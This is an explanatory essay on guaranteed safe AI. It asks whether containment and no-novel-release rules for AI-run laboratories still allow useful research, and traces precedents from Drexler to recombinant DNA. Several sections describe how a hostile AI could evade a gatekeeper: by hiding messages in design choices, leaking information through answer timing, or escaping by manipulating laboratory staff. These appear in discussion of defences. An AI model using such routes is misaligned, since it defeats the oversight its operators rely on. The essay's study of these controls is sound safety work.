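# Whether useful science remains possible under conservative physical safety specifications

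## What do conservative physical safety rules forbid, and where do they meet research?

Conservative physical safety specifications are rules that limit what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may bring about in the physical world, and that forbid many harmless actions to be sure of forbidding the harmful ones. One such rule would let an AI design and test new chemicals inside a sealed laboratory but forbid it from releasing any of them. The rules are part of a wider family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI, in which an AI's outputs take effect only with a checkable, quantified argument that they meet a stated safety standard. They most restrict research into drugs, materials and manufacturing, where the goal is often to make something new. If the rules work, people could let very capable systems work freely in a laboratory without first working out every way a new substance or organism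 might do harm. Rules that are too tight may leave the system unable to do anything useful, a failure called paralysis.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the structure these proposals share, in which a guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. It returns a set because some uncertain outcomes have known probabilities, like a coin toss, but others don't, like the effect of an unknown compound on an unstudied fungus. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of an AI's behaviour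 with a world model; the number might be the probability that no forbidden event occurs. The verifier calculates or bounds that number and produces evidence that outsiders can audit, ideally a formal proof.

Every such guarantee depends on the world model, which can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to bound the effect of these errors. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a behaviour that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 99% after ten steps and about 37% after a thousand. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when a specification depends on a long chain of predictions than when it depends on a short one, which is a large part of the case for simple physical rules.

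The AI in this arrangement does not act on the world directly, because the verifier must approve each output. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses "gatekeeper" for the component that joins the parts and releases only outputs that pass the check. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, would help human experts write the world model and the specification. The models would also search for a proof that a given AI agent keeps within the specification, and a formally verified program would check the proof. Teams of humans would audit the world model, because it is the guarantee's only connection to the real world.

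The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to rapid progress in frontier AI, which had made it more worthwhile to build general verification tools than specialised AI systems to use them. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann added that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. Ammann also named cybersecurity as the first field of application, so the programme will not try its tools first in chemistry or biology laboratories.

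### Why forbid more than the harm

A specification for drug research could restrict harm directly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a limit on "the pathological potency of the identified molecules" for automated medical research, and a check for machines that make DNA to order that rejects sequences useful for producing pathogens or toxic chemicals. Both need a world model that links molecular structure to disease, but they concede that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans. The answer depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Those facts have to be inferred from data, and a molecule that nobody has made has no data of its own.

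Whether anything new left the building is a much easier question. Answering it takes airlocks, filters, waste records and a model of how the building leaks. It does not take a theory of the liver. (Easier is not the same as easy. A trace of an unknown compound in waste water is hard to find, particularly when nobody knows what to look for.)

A rule that nothing new may leave the building is conservative in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense, meaning that following it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. It would stop many new molecules that would do no harm outside. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to state formally, and this rule seems to belong at about that level. It is attractive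 because people could write it down now and argue about it in public.

This approach rests on the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", which Dalrymple proposed in December 2022 and *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality* quotes. It says there is a human-understandable list of features such that humanity very probably survives if an AI's plans keep all of them near zero. If so, nobody would have to formalise all of human values. The hypothesis concerns only survival, so it could be true even if the rules that follow from it are useless for research into, say, cures or better batteries.

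Conservative rules use a modelling technique called sound overapproximation, in which the model includes every outcome that can happen and may include some that cannot. For example, a parent whose child has a nut allergy can treat every biscuit in an unlabelled tin as if it contained nuts. This assumption is probably wrong about most of the biscuits, so good ones will be thrown away, but its errors never put the child at risk.

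Software engineers have long accepted the same trade-off. *A Few Graph-Based Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* explains that a sound automatic check for run-time errors finds every such error in a program but may also raise false alarms. Some of these alarms concern runs of the program that could never occur, according to *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018).

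*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence from within the group behind the 2024 paper, applies the idea to biology. Predicting how ill a virus will make someone would require an impossible amount of detail about that person's body. To guarantee that the virus cannot infect humans at all, the post argues, it is enough to pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus passes. By the post's own account, the check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Even this coarse check needs good models of protein interactions, and it covers only one kind of harm; a virus that cannot infect people may still infect wheat. Rules about buildings and drains are coarser still, and they cover harms that nobody has thought of.

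### Three rules

A default-deny rule forbids everything that has not been expressly permitted. The alternative is to list what is banned. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can catch every dangerous computer program, because there are infinitely many of them. It also proves that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. These theorems rest on facts about computation, so they do not apply directly to molecules, but a list of banned molecules would likewise protect only against dangers that somebody has already listed. A default-deny rule aims to block every danger and accepts that it will also block some harmless things.

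Designs for self-driving laboratories, in which software plans experiments and robots carry them out, already contain a similar but more modest rule. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes formal operating limits for such laboratories and control barrier functions, mathematical conditions that keep a machine within a safe range. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system called VERID that borrows from this framework. VERID simulates each experiment before it runs and checks container volumes, clearances for the robot arm, stirring speeds and a table of which chemicals may be combined. These checks guard against spills, collisions and hazardous reactions, but they do not address what a new compound might do outside the laboratory.

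A no-novel-release rule forbids any substance, material or organism that is new to the environment from leaving controlled premises. It doesn't limit what happens inside, and it lets anything already found in the environment leave freely.

A containment rule allows experiments only inside a sealed facility and sets specific limits on what may leave it. Those limits can apply to existing substances as well as new ones. For example, a rule might cap the release of solvent vapour and heat and prohibit any release of live cells.

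The rules forbid different things, even in ordinary cases. The no-novel-release rule allows spraying a long-used pesticide on an open test field because this releases nothing new, but the containment rule forbids it because the experiment is outdoors. Both rules allow making a new plastic in a sealed chamber and burning it there to known gases, but a default-deny rule forbids this unless that kind of synthesis is on the permitted list. When all three rules apply, the AI may run listed experiments in a sealed building that releases nothing new except information. Anything else would need an exception, granted case by case.

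### What "release" could mean

Much of the disagreement about these rules comes from very different readings of the word "release". On the strictest reading, a single molecule in a drain, in the exhaust air or on a technician's sleeve is a release, and almost no wet chemistry could meet that standard with certainty. A more workable version sets a threshold quantity or concentration, but someone must then choose the number for a substance whose potency nobody knows. A threshold makes less sense for organisms, because one living cell that escapes can multiply.

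Under looser readings, release begins with a deliberate act. That could be when the first person outside the laboratory swallows the substance, when someone plants the first seed in an open field, or only when a product goes on sale. For example, a volunteer in a drug trial takes a pill at a clinic, goes home, and over the next days passes the drug and its breakdown products into the sewer. The strict reading counts this as a release starting on the first day of the trial, while the loosest counts no release until the drug goes on sale.

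The meaning of "new to the environment" can be disputed in a similar way. A compound that one soil bacterium makes in minute amounts is not new in the plainest sense, but a lake containing a tonne of it would be something new.

The no-novel-release rule is harder to apply to information. A file with the recipe for a molecule is not a substance, so the rule as worded allows its release. But Dalrymple and colleagues hold that it is often better to verify the consequences of an AI's outputs than the outputs alone, and a recipe may lead a factory to make the molecule. If the specification covers such consequences, the rule applies when the AI hands over its design. If it covers only what the AI and its robots do themselves, the rule does little to stop humans from making the molecule elsewhere.

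### A new medicine, stage by stage

Research on a new product goes through roughly seven stages: a hypothesis, design on a computer, synthesis, laboratory tests, tests in people or in the field, scale-up, and sale. Real projects return to earlier stages and skip others, but this order is accurate enough to show where the rules restrict research.

Suppose an AI is asked to find a pill for a kidney disease. It reads the literature and proposes that blocking a certain protein would slow the damage. It designs several thousand molecules that might block it and picks twenty. A robot makes a few milligrams of each, and only one passes tests on cells and then mice. Volunteers take it first, then patients. A manufacturer works out how to make it by the tonne, and pharmacies sell it. The table is based on a literal reading of the rules, which lets a design leave the building but not the substance,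 whoever carries it.

| Stage | Default-deny rule | No-novel-release rule | Containment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Passes if written reports are on the permitted list | Passes | Passes |
| Computer design | Passes if designs are on the list | Passes | Passes |
| Synthesis | Stops unless the list covers the reaction | Stops only if traces in drains or air count as release | Passes inside the facility |
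| Laboratory tests | Stops unless the list covers the test | Stops only if traces count | Passes inside the facility |
| Tests in people | Stops unless the list covers the trial | Stops if a treated volunteer who goes home counts as release | Stops unless volunteers stay inside |
| Scale-up | Stops unless the list covers the process | Stops if traces from the plant count | Stops unless the plant is itself sealed |
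| Sale | Stops unless the list covers the product | Stops on every reading | Stops, because the limits on what goes out hold the product in |

The results in the default-deny column depend entirely on who writes the list and how generous they are. The no-novel-release column is more informative because the same rule stops the medicine at synthesis under the strictest reading of "release" and at sale under the loosest. If the list is generous, traces are tolerated and the building is sealed, the medicine can complete its laboratory tests but cannot be given to a human volunteer.

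That stop follows from the approach itself, and Dalrymple has drawn a line close to it for specifications that protect boundaries, including the one between a person's body and everything outside. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes him as expecting such a specification to keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the boundary and acting on it would conflict with leaving the boundary intact. The kidney pill raises the same conflict because it also acts inside the body.

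How much the stop limits useful science depends on what counts as useful. A result is useful if it reaches patients, products or working knowledge sooner than it would have without AI. Suppose the AI finds in one year a drug that human chemists would have found in four. If the drug never leaves the sealed building, patients gain nothing, though chemists elsewhere gain something if they learn from the test data why the other nineteen candidates failed. If someone releases the drug into an ordinary clinical trial that runs at the usual pace, patients get it three years early. An AI under no such rules might have saved them six. That three-year shortfall is part of what Dalrymple and colleagues call a "safety tax", the loss a safety measure imposes on whoever adopts it, and a system can be useful even when that loss is large.

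## Do the rules leave an AI anything useful to do?

Almost any safety specification lets an AI do nothing, and critics of conservative specifications fear that this will be its only option. One critic raised this with Dalrymple in the comments on the forum post announcing the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. The critic could see no specification that was both achievable and sufficient for safety. Since nobody knows which specification is right, an AI might have to act cautiously enough to satisfy a whole range of candidates, and the critic expected paralysis in one of two forms. The AI might do nothing, or it might push the world onto the path that is least harmful by the candidates' standards and keep it there. That path could still be bad, because the candidates specify only what to avoid.

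Suppose each of 20 candidate specifications allows 90% of the experiments a laboratory wants to run, and each rules out its 10% independently of the others. Only about 12% of the experiments would satisfy all 20. With 100 candidates, about one in 38,000 would. But real candidates would overlap a good deal, and if all of them ruled out the same 10%, the laboratory would lose only that 10%.

In another discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic asked how an AI that is conservative over a million models could do anything. A defender answered with the example of a building picked at random from anywhere on earth. Any particular floor plan has less than a one in a million chance of being right, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. Models that differ on nearly everything can still make the same prediction about the one fact a decision depends on. They would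 probably all predict that a robot arm can move a sealed flask across a bench, but their predictions would differ for a new molecule in a river, because nobody knows what it would do there.

### The solar panel robots

Dalrymple accepted much of the objection. He replied that an AI that does nothing is "the most likely failure mode" of the approach, which aims to avoid the worst outcomes rather than bring about the best. But he thought people could specify some valuable and ambitious tasks without paralyzing the AI. His example was a team of robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. He conceded that such tasks would not be enough to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophically dangerous AI.

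The solar panel example works because people know what a finished installation looks like, and a camera can check for a broken roof or an injured cat. Plenty of laboratory work is similar, such as growing a known crystal, purifying a known protein, or running the same test on 10,000 samples. Finding out why a kidney disease gets worse is different, because nobody can describe the result in advance. The example therefore supports automated laboratory labour better than it supports discovery.

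To address the second form of paralysis, in which the AI locks the world into one path, Dalrymple suggested that the AI choose the plan whose probability distribution over outcomes is as close as possible to the distribution over possible futures where the goal comes about anyway. For example, an AI that had to put panels on a thousand roofs by June could take over the local electricity company. This plan would score badly because nobody takes over the company in most futures where a thousand roofs get panels by June. He also suggested giving goals a time limit, so that the AI would have no reason to control the world after a set date.

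The critic saw problems with both ideas. A penalty on making extra facts more certain would also discourage good outcomes, since people want many things that no specification mentions. A time limit removes any guarantee about what happens afterwards, which matters in chemistry because a compound can stay in the soil for decades after the project that made it has closed. The first idea also seems to suit ordinary goals better than scientific ones. Futures in which a thousand roofs get panels are easy to imagine, but futures in which someone cures a stubborn disease by next June are rare and strange, and nobody knows much about what else would happen in them.

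The critic's most important point for research was that a system that can help in unforeseen ways can probably also do harm in unforeseen ways, so rules that prevent the harm also prevent some of the help. That loss is small for a robot on the roof, because nobody wants surprises from it, but much of the value of science comes from surprises. The physical rules limit the loss because they restrict matter but not ideas. An AI in a sealed laboratory may still make a surprising discovery and write it up.

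Dalrymple wrote that the strongest AI systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance, until someone solves the much harder problem of aligning AI with human values. He thought narrow deployments with agreed specifications could still produce world-changing economic growth. A chemist would then receive a verified design but could not ask the system why it works. That is a real loss, because such explanations often let other chemists design the next ten molecules themselves.

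### Feasible does not mean useful

Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that humanity very probably survives if a short list of features stays near zero, and that people can feasibly keep them there, with high probability, using technology within the reach of science. The second part bears on whether the rules would paralyze an AI, because it excludes lists that are impossible to satisfy. For example, a rule that nobody may ever breathe a man-made molecule might prevent some disasters, but every new carpet would break it by releasing such molecules into the air.

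But people might meet the safety conditions and still get no useful work done. For research to be useful under these conditions, some plans must keep every feature near zero and also produce something valuable. The solar panel robots example gives a reason to think such plans exist for one kind of task, but each kind of research needs its own argument.

Many of the features in Dalrymple's plan are violations of boundaries. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (davidad is Dalrymple's online name) describes these as the boundaries around humans, to some degree plants and animals, and perhaps nations. It treats protecting them as a large part of safety but not all of it. Dalrymple expected boundary protection to stop pandemics but probably not cancer. Even against pandemics, this approach is limited because vaccines, like pathogens, have to enter the body. Air filters and early detection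 fit it better.

Critics of boundary protection have pointed out that surgeons rightly cross their patients' boundaries. The usual answer is that the patients have consented. Consent would also cover a volunteer who swallows an experimental kidney pill, but not people downstream who get traces of the drug in their water. Consent is much harder to define formally than skin. For example, a patient who agrees because a persuasive AI talked her into it has not meaningfully consented.

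### How a harmless experiment fails the check

In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple accepts that nobody will have enough information to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe. He proposes guaranteed bounds on the probability instead. The gatekeeper would then compare the highest risk the verifier cannot rule out with a threshold that people have chosen. The impossible outcomes in a sound overapproximation can push that risk above the threshold, so the gatekeeper would block actions whose real risk is acceptable.

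Suppose an experiment's true added risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100 million, but the verifier can prove only that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. If the threshold is 1 in a million, the gatekeeper refuses the experiment because the provable bound is a thousand times too high, even though the true risk is a hundred times lower than the threshold. The gatekeeper cannot distinguish this experiment from one with the same provable bound and a true risk of 1 in 10,000, so it refuses both.

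More data would tighten the bound, but slowly. If n independent trials cause no harm, a standard statistical rule puts the risk per trial below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is weaker than a proof, but it gives a sense of scale. Bounding the risk at 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless trials, and bounding it at 1 in a million takes about 3 million, far more than the number of people in an ordinary drug trial. The number of trials depends on the risk threshold, so a very safe compound needs as many as one that only just passes.

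Sealing the experiment in is an easier way to lower the bound. If a new compound can do harm only by escaping, the risk equals the chance of escape times the chance of harm given an escape. The verifier can assume the worst, that any escape would do harm, so the risk is at most the chance of escape. If engineers can then show that this chance is below 1 in a million, the experiment passes even though nobody knows anything about the compound. But this works only while the compound stays inside.

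A fixed limit on total risk also allows less risk per experiment when an AI works faster, and speed is much of what AI offers science. Dalrymple told the forum critic that a reasonable threshold might be, for example, one catastrophic event per millennium. An AI that runs 1,000 experiments a day would run about 365 million in that time, so if the risk were shared equally, each experiment could carry a risk of about 1 in 365 million. The experiment with a true risk of 1 in 100 million would then fail even if the verifier knew its risk exactly.

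Engineers can make some checks less strict by having a simpler, more cautious controller stand by while an advanced one runs the system. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes this arrangement. The verifier has to prove only that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next step or two, not that the advanced controller will always keep it safe. A chemical reactor could then run hotter, as long as the cooling could still bring the temperature back down. But nobody has a backup controller for a microbe released into a river, so the method helps much more with experiments than with releases.

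### Caution cannot replace knowledge

Allowing for more uncertainty makes a model safer to rely on, but it doesn't help the model tell good actions from bad ones. A critic of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues made this point about software. If the world model cannot distinguish safe code from code with a hidden, exploitable flaw, a conservative gatekeeper using that model would never let any code run. The critic thought a model that could make this distinction would probably need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it was checking.

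A defender replied that the model needs to predict only the variables the specification mentions. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. Similarly, a detailed model of the human body might let a verifier prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, which would support many safety proofs for AI that develops drugs. The defender admitted that no such model existed but thought AI tools could plausibly help build one before long.

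The critic was not persuaded, because the variables that matter for safety can depend on almost anything else. Both sides are right about different cases. Whether a bridge stands depends on a few factors that engineers already know. Whether a drug damages the liver depends on enzymes, genes, diet, other medicines and probably some processes that nobody has discovered. A model that could reliably predict liver damage would be a major achievement in biology. But a constrained AI could help build it, since the work requires only computing and sealed laboratory tests, and the finished model might justify looser rules.

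Ammann's screen for viruses raises the same problem, since it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. She sketches a way to recover some of the lost value. Instead of banning every DNA sequence that might help something enter a cell, which would block many useful drugs, people would develop an antibody to neutralise each potential threat, refuse to make only the sequences for which no antibody would work, and monitor the environment for the rest. This would let more therapies through, but someone would first have to develop and stock a great many antibodies. Ammann says the scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

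Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, described a simpler arrangement in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the DNA synthesis machine would make nothing else. No computer would need to work out which sequences are safe for humans. This default-deny rule is much easier to verify than Ammann's screen, but the board would have to judge every new sequence itself, so gene therapy research could go no faster than the board's reviews.

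### Measuring harm against doing nothing

The 2026 revision of Dalrymple's ARIA thesis, which Ammann wrote, gives an example of a specification that could rule out fewer useful actions by limiting the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". P(H | a) is the probability of harm H if the AI takes action a, and P(H | 0) is the probability if it does nothing. An absolute rule requires P(H | a) to be below a threshold, while the relative rule, on one natural reading, requires only that P(H | a) − P(H | 0) be below it.

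Switching from an absolute threshold to a relative one matters most when the world is already dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a severe pandemic in the next decade even if the AI does nothing. Under an absolute threshold of 1 in a million, every action fails, including doing nothing. Under the relative rule, doing nothing always scores zero, and other actions are scored only on the risk they add, which can be negative. For example, a project to develop a new antiviral might carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of starting an outbreak but lower the chance of a pandemic from 20% to 19%. It passes easily if the rule counts the net change in risk, but fails if the rule counts only the harm the project itself might cause.

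Subtraction causes another problem when the verifier has only bounds. If the model puts the chance of a pandemic between 10% and 30% in both futures, the worst-case difference is 20 percentage points, and the gatekeeper refuses everything again. To avoid this, the model has to use the same values for the unknown facts in both futures so that they cancel out. This is fairly easy for an experiment in a sealed room, because the two futures differ only inside the room, but much harder for a drug that millions of people take.

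"Doing nothing" can also mean different things. If the AI doesn't make a certain solvent, human chemists might make it two years later. The AI adds two years of exposure compared with that future, but all of the exposure compared with one in which nobody ever makes the solvent. Someone has to choose the baseline, and the choice could decide whether the work goes ahead.

The hardest choice is whether to count the people who will die without a new treatment. If the specification leaves them out, withholding a cure does not count as harm. If it includes them, the verifier needs trustworthy predictions about the cure's benefits as well as its dangers, and conservative rules were attractive because they avoided such predictions.

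This problem is older than guaranteed safe AI. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein tried to define "low impact" in general, so that a powerful AI would not change the world much even if somebody gave it a dangerous goal. They also had to discuss how such an AI could still have the effects its users wanted. A cure for a common disease changes millions of lives, so its impact is huge by any neutral measure of change. The no-novel-release rule partly avoids this difficulty because it covers only new matter that leaves the building, so a published theory that transformed medicine would count as having no impact.

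### Proving that an answer is the only one

If nothing new may leave the building except information, the value of the research depends on that information. But a dangerous AI could misuse information too, for example by hiding a message to its users or to other computers in details of a design that don't affect how the design works. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann proposes to prevent this by requiring two proofs. One shows that the answer is correct and keeps within the safety specification, and the other shows that it is the only such answer. The AI can then only give that answer or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information, however long the answer is.

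Some problems have only one answer. Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so an AI that factorises a number has no room to hide anything in the result. Scientific problems are rarely like this. Suppose 1,024 different molecules would all meet the requirements for the kidney pill. Choosing one of them conveys 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. Choosing a batch of 20 to test conveys about 139 bits, and the AI would also have some freedom in how to make them.

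People could remove some of this freedom without losing anything. For example, chemists can write the same molecule as many different strings of text, but software can convert them all to one standard string. People could also ask for the best molecule instead of any adequate one. There may well be only one best molecule, but proving that a candidate is the best means ruling out every other possible molecule, and there are far too many to check. If chemists limit the search to a fixed library of a million compounds and score them with a published formula, anyone can verify the winner. But then an ordinary computer program could find it, and the AI has little left to contribute.

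For these reasons most science would need Ammann's fallback, which is to give up uniqueness and put an upper limit on the entropy of the AI's choice, a measure of how much information the choice can carry. A limit of 10 bits would allow a free choice among the 1,024 molecules and would also limit how much harm a hostile AI could do by choosing badly. If each molecule has a 1 in 100 million chance of being catastrophic, the chance that at least one of the 1,024 is catastrophic is at most about 1 in 100,000. An AI that knew which molecule was catastrophic could always pick it, so the verifier has to assume the higher figure. That is about ten times the threshold of 1 in a million, although a molecule picked at random would have passed easily.

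Nobody knows how many bits would be safe. One reader of Ammann's post read it as assuming that people can withstand any message below some number of bits, and pointed out that the AI could leak extra information by answering some questions faster than others. In the earlier forum exchange, Dalrymple had suggested training the AI to tend towards simple designs and to have no strong preference among equally simple ones. He wanted to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025. His critic replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out, and that an experiment that finds no problem doesn't guarantee there isn't one.

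Even the proof of uniqueness protects only against hidden messages. If the specification doesn't cover some kind of harm, the only correct answer may be harmful.

### What share of valuable work would qualify?

Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked whether the proposal amounts to using powerful AI only where people can formally verify soundness and uniqueness and, if so, what fraction of economically valuable work that would cover. The closest thing to an estimate is a target in Dalrymple's original ARIA thesis, which aimed for more than 5% of the potential value of unconstrained AI. The target isn't evidence that 5% is achievable, but if unconstrained AI would be worth trillions of pounds a year, 5% of that would pay for a great deal of science.

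Ammann expects the approach to work in fields that scientists already understand well and where small disturbances don't grow into large, unpredictable ones. Her examples are electrical grids, supply chains and the management of research and development. She does not think it suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. She also expects that many narrow applications could add up to something fairly general.

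Conservative safety specifications are awkward for science because researchers mostly work on what they don't yet understand. But much of the work around a discovery is better understood than the discovery itself. The revision of Dalrymple's thesis lists clinical trial optimisation, bioreactor monitoring and tuning, industrial process control, and vaccine and drug supply chains as possible applications. A plant that grows cells for a known vaccine could waste fewer batches without releasing anything new. For scientific modelling, such as models of epidemics or the climate, the thesis suggests that verifiers might check a model's consistency rather than its correctness. That could make science more reliable, but a consistent model of a new molecule can still be wrong about what the molecule does.

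Some critics think even these hopes are too high. One of them, who had attended the workshop where the group drafted the 2024 paper, called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. (An overapproximation that treats every action as possibly catastrophic is sound but useless.) He also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when arguing that the programme is feasible, but about the urgent dangers of advanced AI when arguing that it is important. He called the whole programme vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old, and ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests. ARIA has since chosen cybersecurity as its first field, so a successful first demonstration would be little evidence about new drugs or materials.

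The complaint is fair to the most ambitious uses of the approach, such as proving that a new drug is harmless. It has less force against rules about buildings, which need a much simpler model. (A separate charge, that AI limited to answering formal questions could not compete with freer systems, concerns adoption.)

### How capable an AI?

Everything so far assumes that the rules can contain the AI. Ammann claims this only for a certain range of capabilities. The range begins with systems more capable than those that could greatly help a malicious person cause large-scale harm. It includes systems that might manipulate people, copy themselves out of a laboratory's computers, or carry out research and improve themselves without human help. It stops short of systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This upper limit makes sense because a world model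 built on known physics cannot bound the effects of unknown physics.

This range is probably wide enough for medicine. A better kidney pill needs a lot of new biology but no new physics. The limit could matter more in materials research, where new physical effects are sometimes the goal. However, an effect found in a sealed experiment is less worrying than one an AI works out privately and then uses.

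*A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more pessimistic. MIRI wants an international moratorium on frontier AI development. The note considers a scenario in which a single international project does all of this development and applies its AI to medicine. It concludes that if the project built biomedical AI at or above human level, most ways of running the project would kill everyone on Earth. It argues that general intelligence helps solve medical problems, so an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually work out much about the wider world, including the people who might switch it off.

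But MIRI describes one project that could produce useful medical AI, which it would regard as "merely extremely dangerous". A weak AI would read medical papers and translate the facts into a special language, leaving out everything about human psychology, programming and the wider world. The project would train a narrower AI on those facts alone and stop at the first warning sign. MIRI thinks this AI might find cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before any warning sign appeared. It would still prefer that nobody tried, and says it would trust no more than about ten people to run the project.

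Ammann's gatekeeper limits what a very capable AI can do, while MIRI's project would limit what the AI knows and how capable it becomes. If MIRI is right, rules about airlocks and drains would not be enough, because an AI might escape by manipulating the people who work in the lab. Ammann also considers manipulation a danger, so she wants to limit information as well as physical action. MIRI's approach would also make the AI less useful. An AI that has never learned how people behave could help find a molecule, but it would be poor at planning a trial in which patients forget their pills, drop out or hide their symptoms.

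## How much research can be done behind containment?

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, molecular machines that put atoms together to order. Some would be able to copy themselves, and a badly designed one that got loose might never stop. Drexler still thought scientists would need freely programmable assemblers for their studies, and engineers would need them to test designs. He therefore proposed a laboratory where people could build anything they liked, however dangerous, because only information could leave, and a containment rule gives an AI the same freedom under the same limit.

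### A laboratory the size of a thumb

Drexler's sealed assembler laboratory looks like a computer accessory, with a plug at one end and a tiny, powerful computer behind it. The user steers a simulated robot arm on a screen to build things out of simulated atoms. The computer makes a real arm do the same with real atoms, and corrects the simulation whenever the results differ. The real arm works in a cavity no wider than a human hair, which has room for millions of assemblers.

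The shells around the cavity are, from the inside out, a layer of sensors, a strong casing, a demolition charge of metal and oxidiser, heat insulation, a thick sphere of diamond composite, and a second layer of sensors. If anything punctures either layer of sensors, the charge burns in a fraction of a second and destroys the cavity's contents, while the diamond holds in the pressure. Only fine wires for power and signals cross the shells.

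*Unbounding the Future*, a later book on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, explains why such a small wall could be so strong. A centimetre is 10,000 times the width of a one-micron machine, so the equivalent for a person 1.7 metres tall would be a wall 17 kilometres thick.

Useful designs would reach the public through a separate device, the limited assembler, which makes only what its builders programmed it to make and cannot copy itself freely. Limited assemblers would be programmed to produce a design after a public review of its safety. *Unbounding the Future* therefore divides nanomachines into experimental devices, which stay in containment, and approved products. It proposes letting inventors try ideas in containment "without seeking prior approval from a cumbersome committee", though people would still need approval to use the results outside.

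The design assumes that the research will fit inside the cavity, which could hold a few hundred human cells but not a mouse. Drexler thought biomedical engineers could test early cell-repair machines there. Perhaps they could, but they would learn little about how those machines affect a liver over ten years.

Drexler's proposal also assumes that information is fairly safe to let out. This is plausible in his scenario because people outside have only limited assemblers. Someone who designed a dangerous replicator and took the file home would have nothing to build it with. Biologists today can order DNA from a company, so it is much easier to turn a design into a real organism.

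Finally, building the containment walls requires the same advanced nanotechnology that makes them necessary. Drexler hoped that a trustworthy group would develop it first. He called his measures "delaying tactics" and expected others to develop assemblers independently eventually. The delay would give people time to build defences.

By 2004 Drexler had decided that much of the danger from self-replicating nanomachines was avoidable. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper in which Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular-scale manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves. They argued that tiny tools fixed in place inside a factory would do the job more efficiently, and that a tool taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. They concluded that governments should prohibit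 anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. If researchers can get the benefit without creating the hazard, this is better than containment. Biologists have less room to do this, because the cells they work with already copy themselves.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

Nobody has built Drexler's laboratory, but biologists had already worked under similar rules. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, making recombinant DNA. They did not know whether a gut bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus could spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The second would join DNA from animal viruses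 to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. Their summary statement said that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should not be done yet, even in the best facilities available.

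The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines for the research it funded, which it issued in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good habits, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks and treated waste. They also set levels of biological containment, which depended on how unlikely the host bacterium was to survive outside. For example, Roy Curtiss and his colleagues in Alabama bred a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that needed chemicals rarely found outside a laboratory. (Drexler later suggested the same trick for his replicators, which would depend on special synthetic "vitamins".)

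The 1976 NIH guidelines banned the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA. They also barred cultures of more than ten litres if the recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product, because the chance of escape normally grows with culture size. NIH could make exceptions for work of direct benefit to society. These rules come close to a containment rule plus a no-novel-release rule for organisms, and they left scientists free to publish what they learned.

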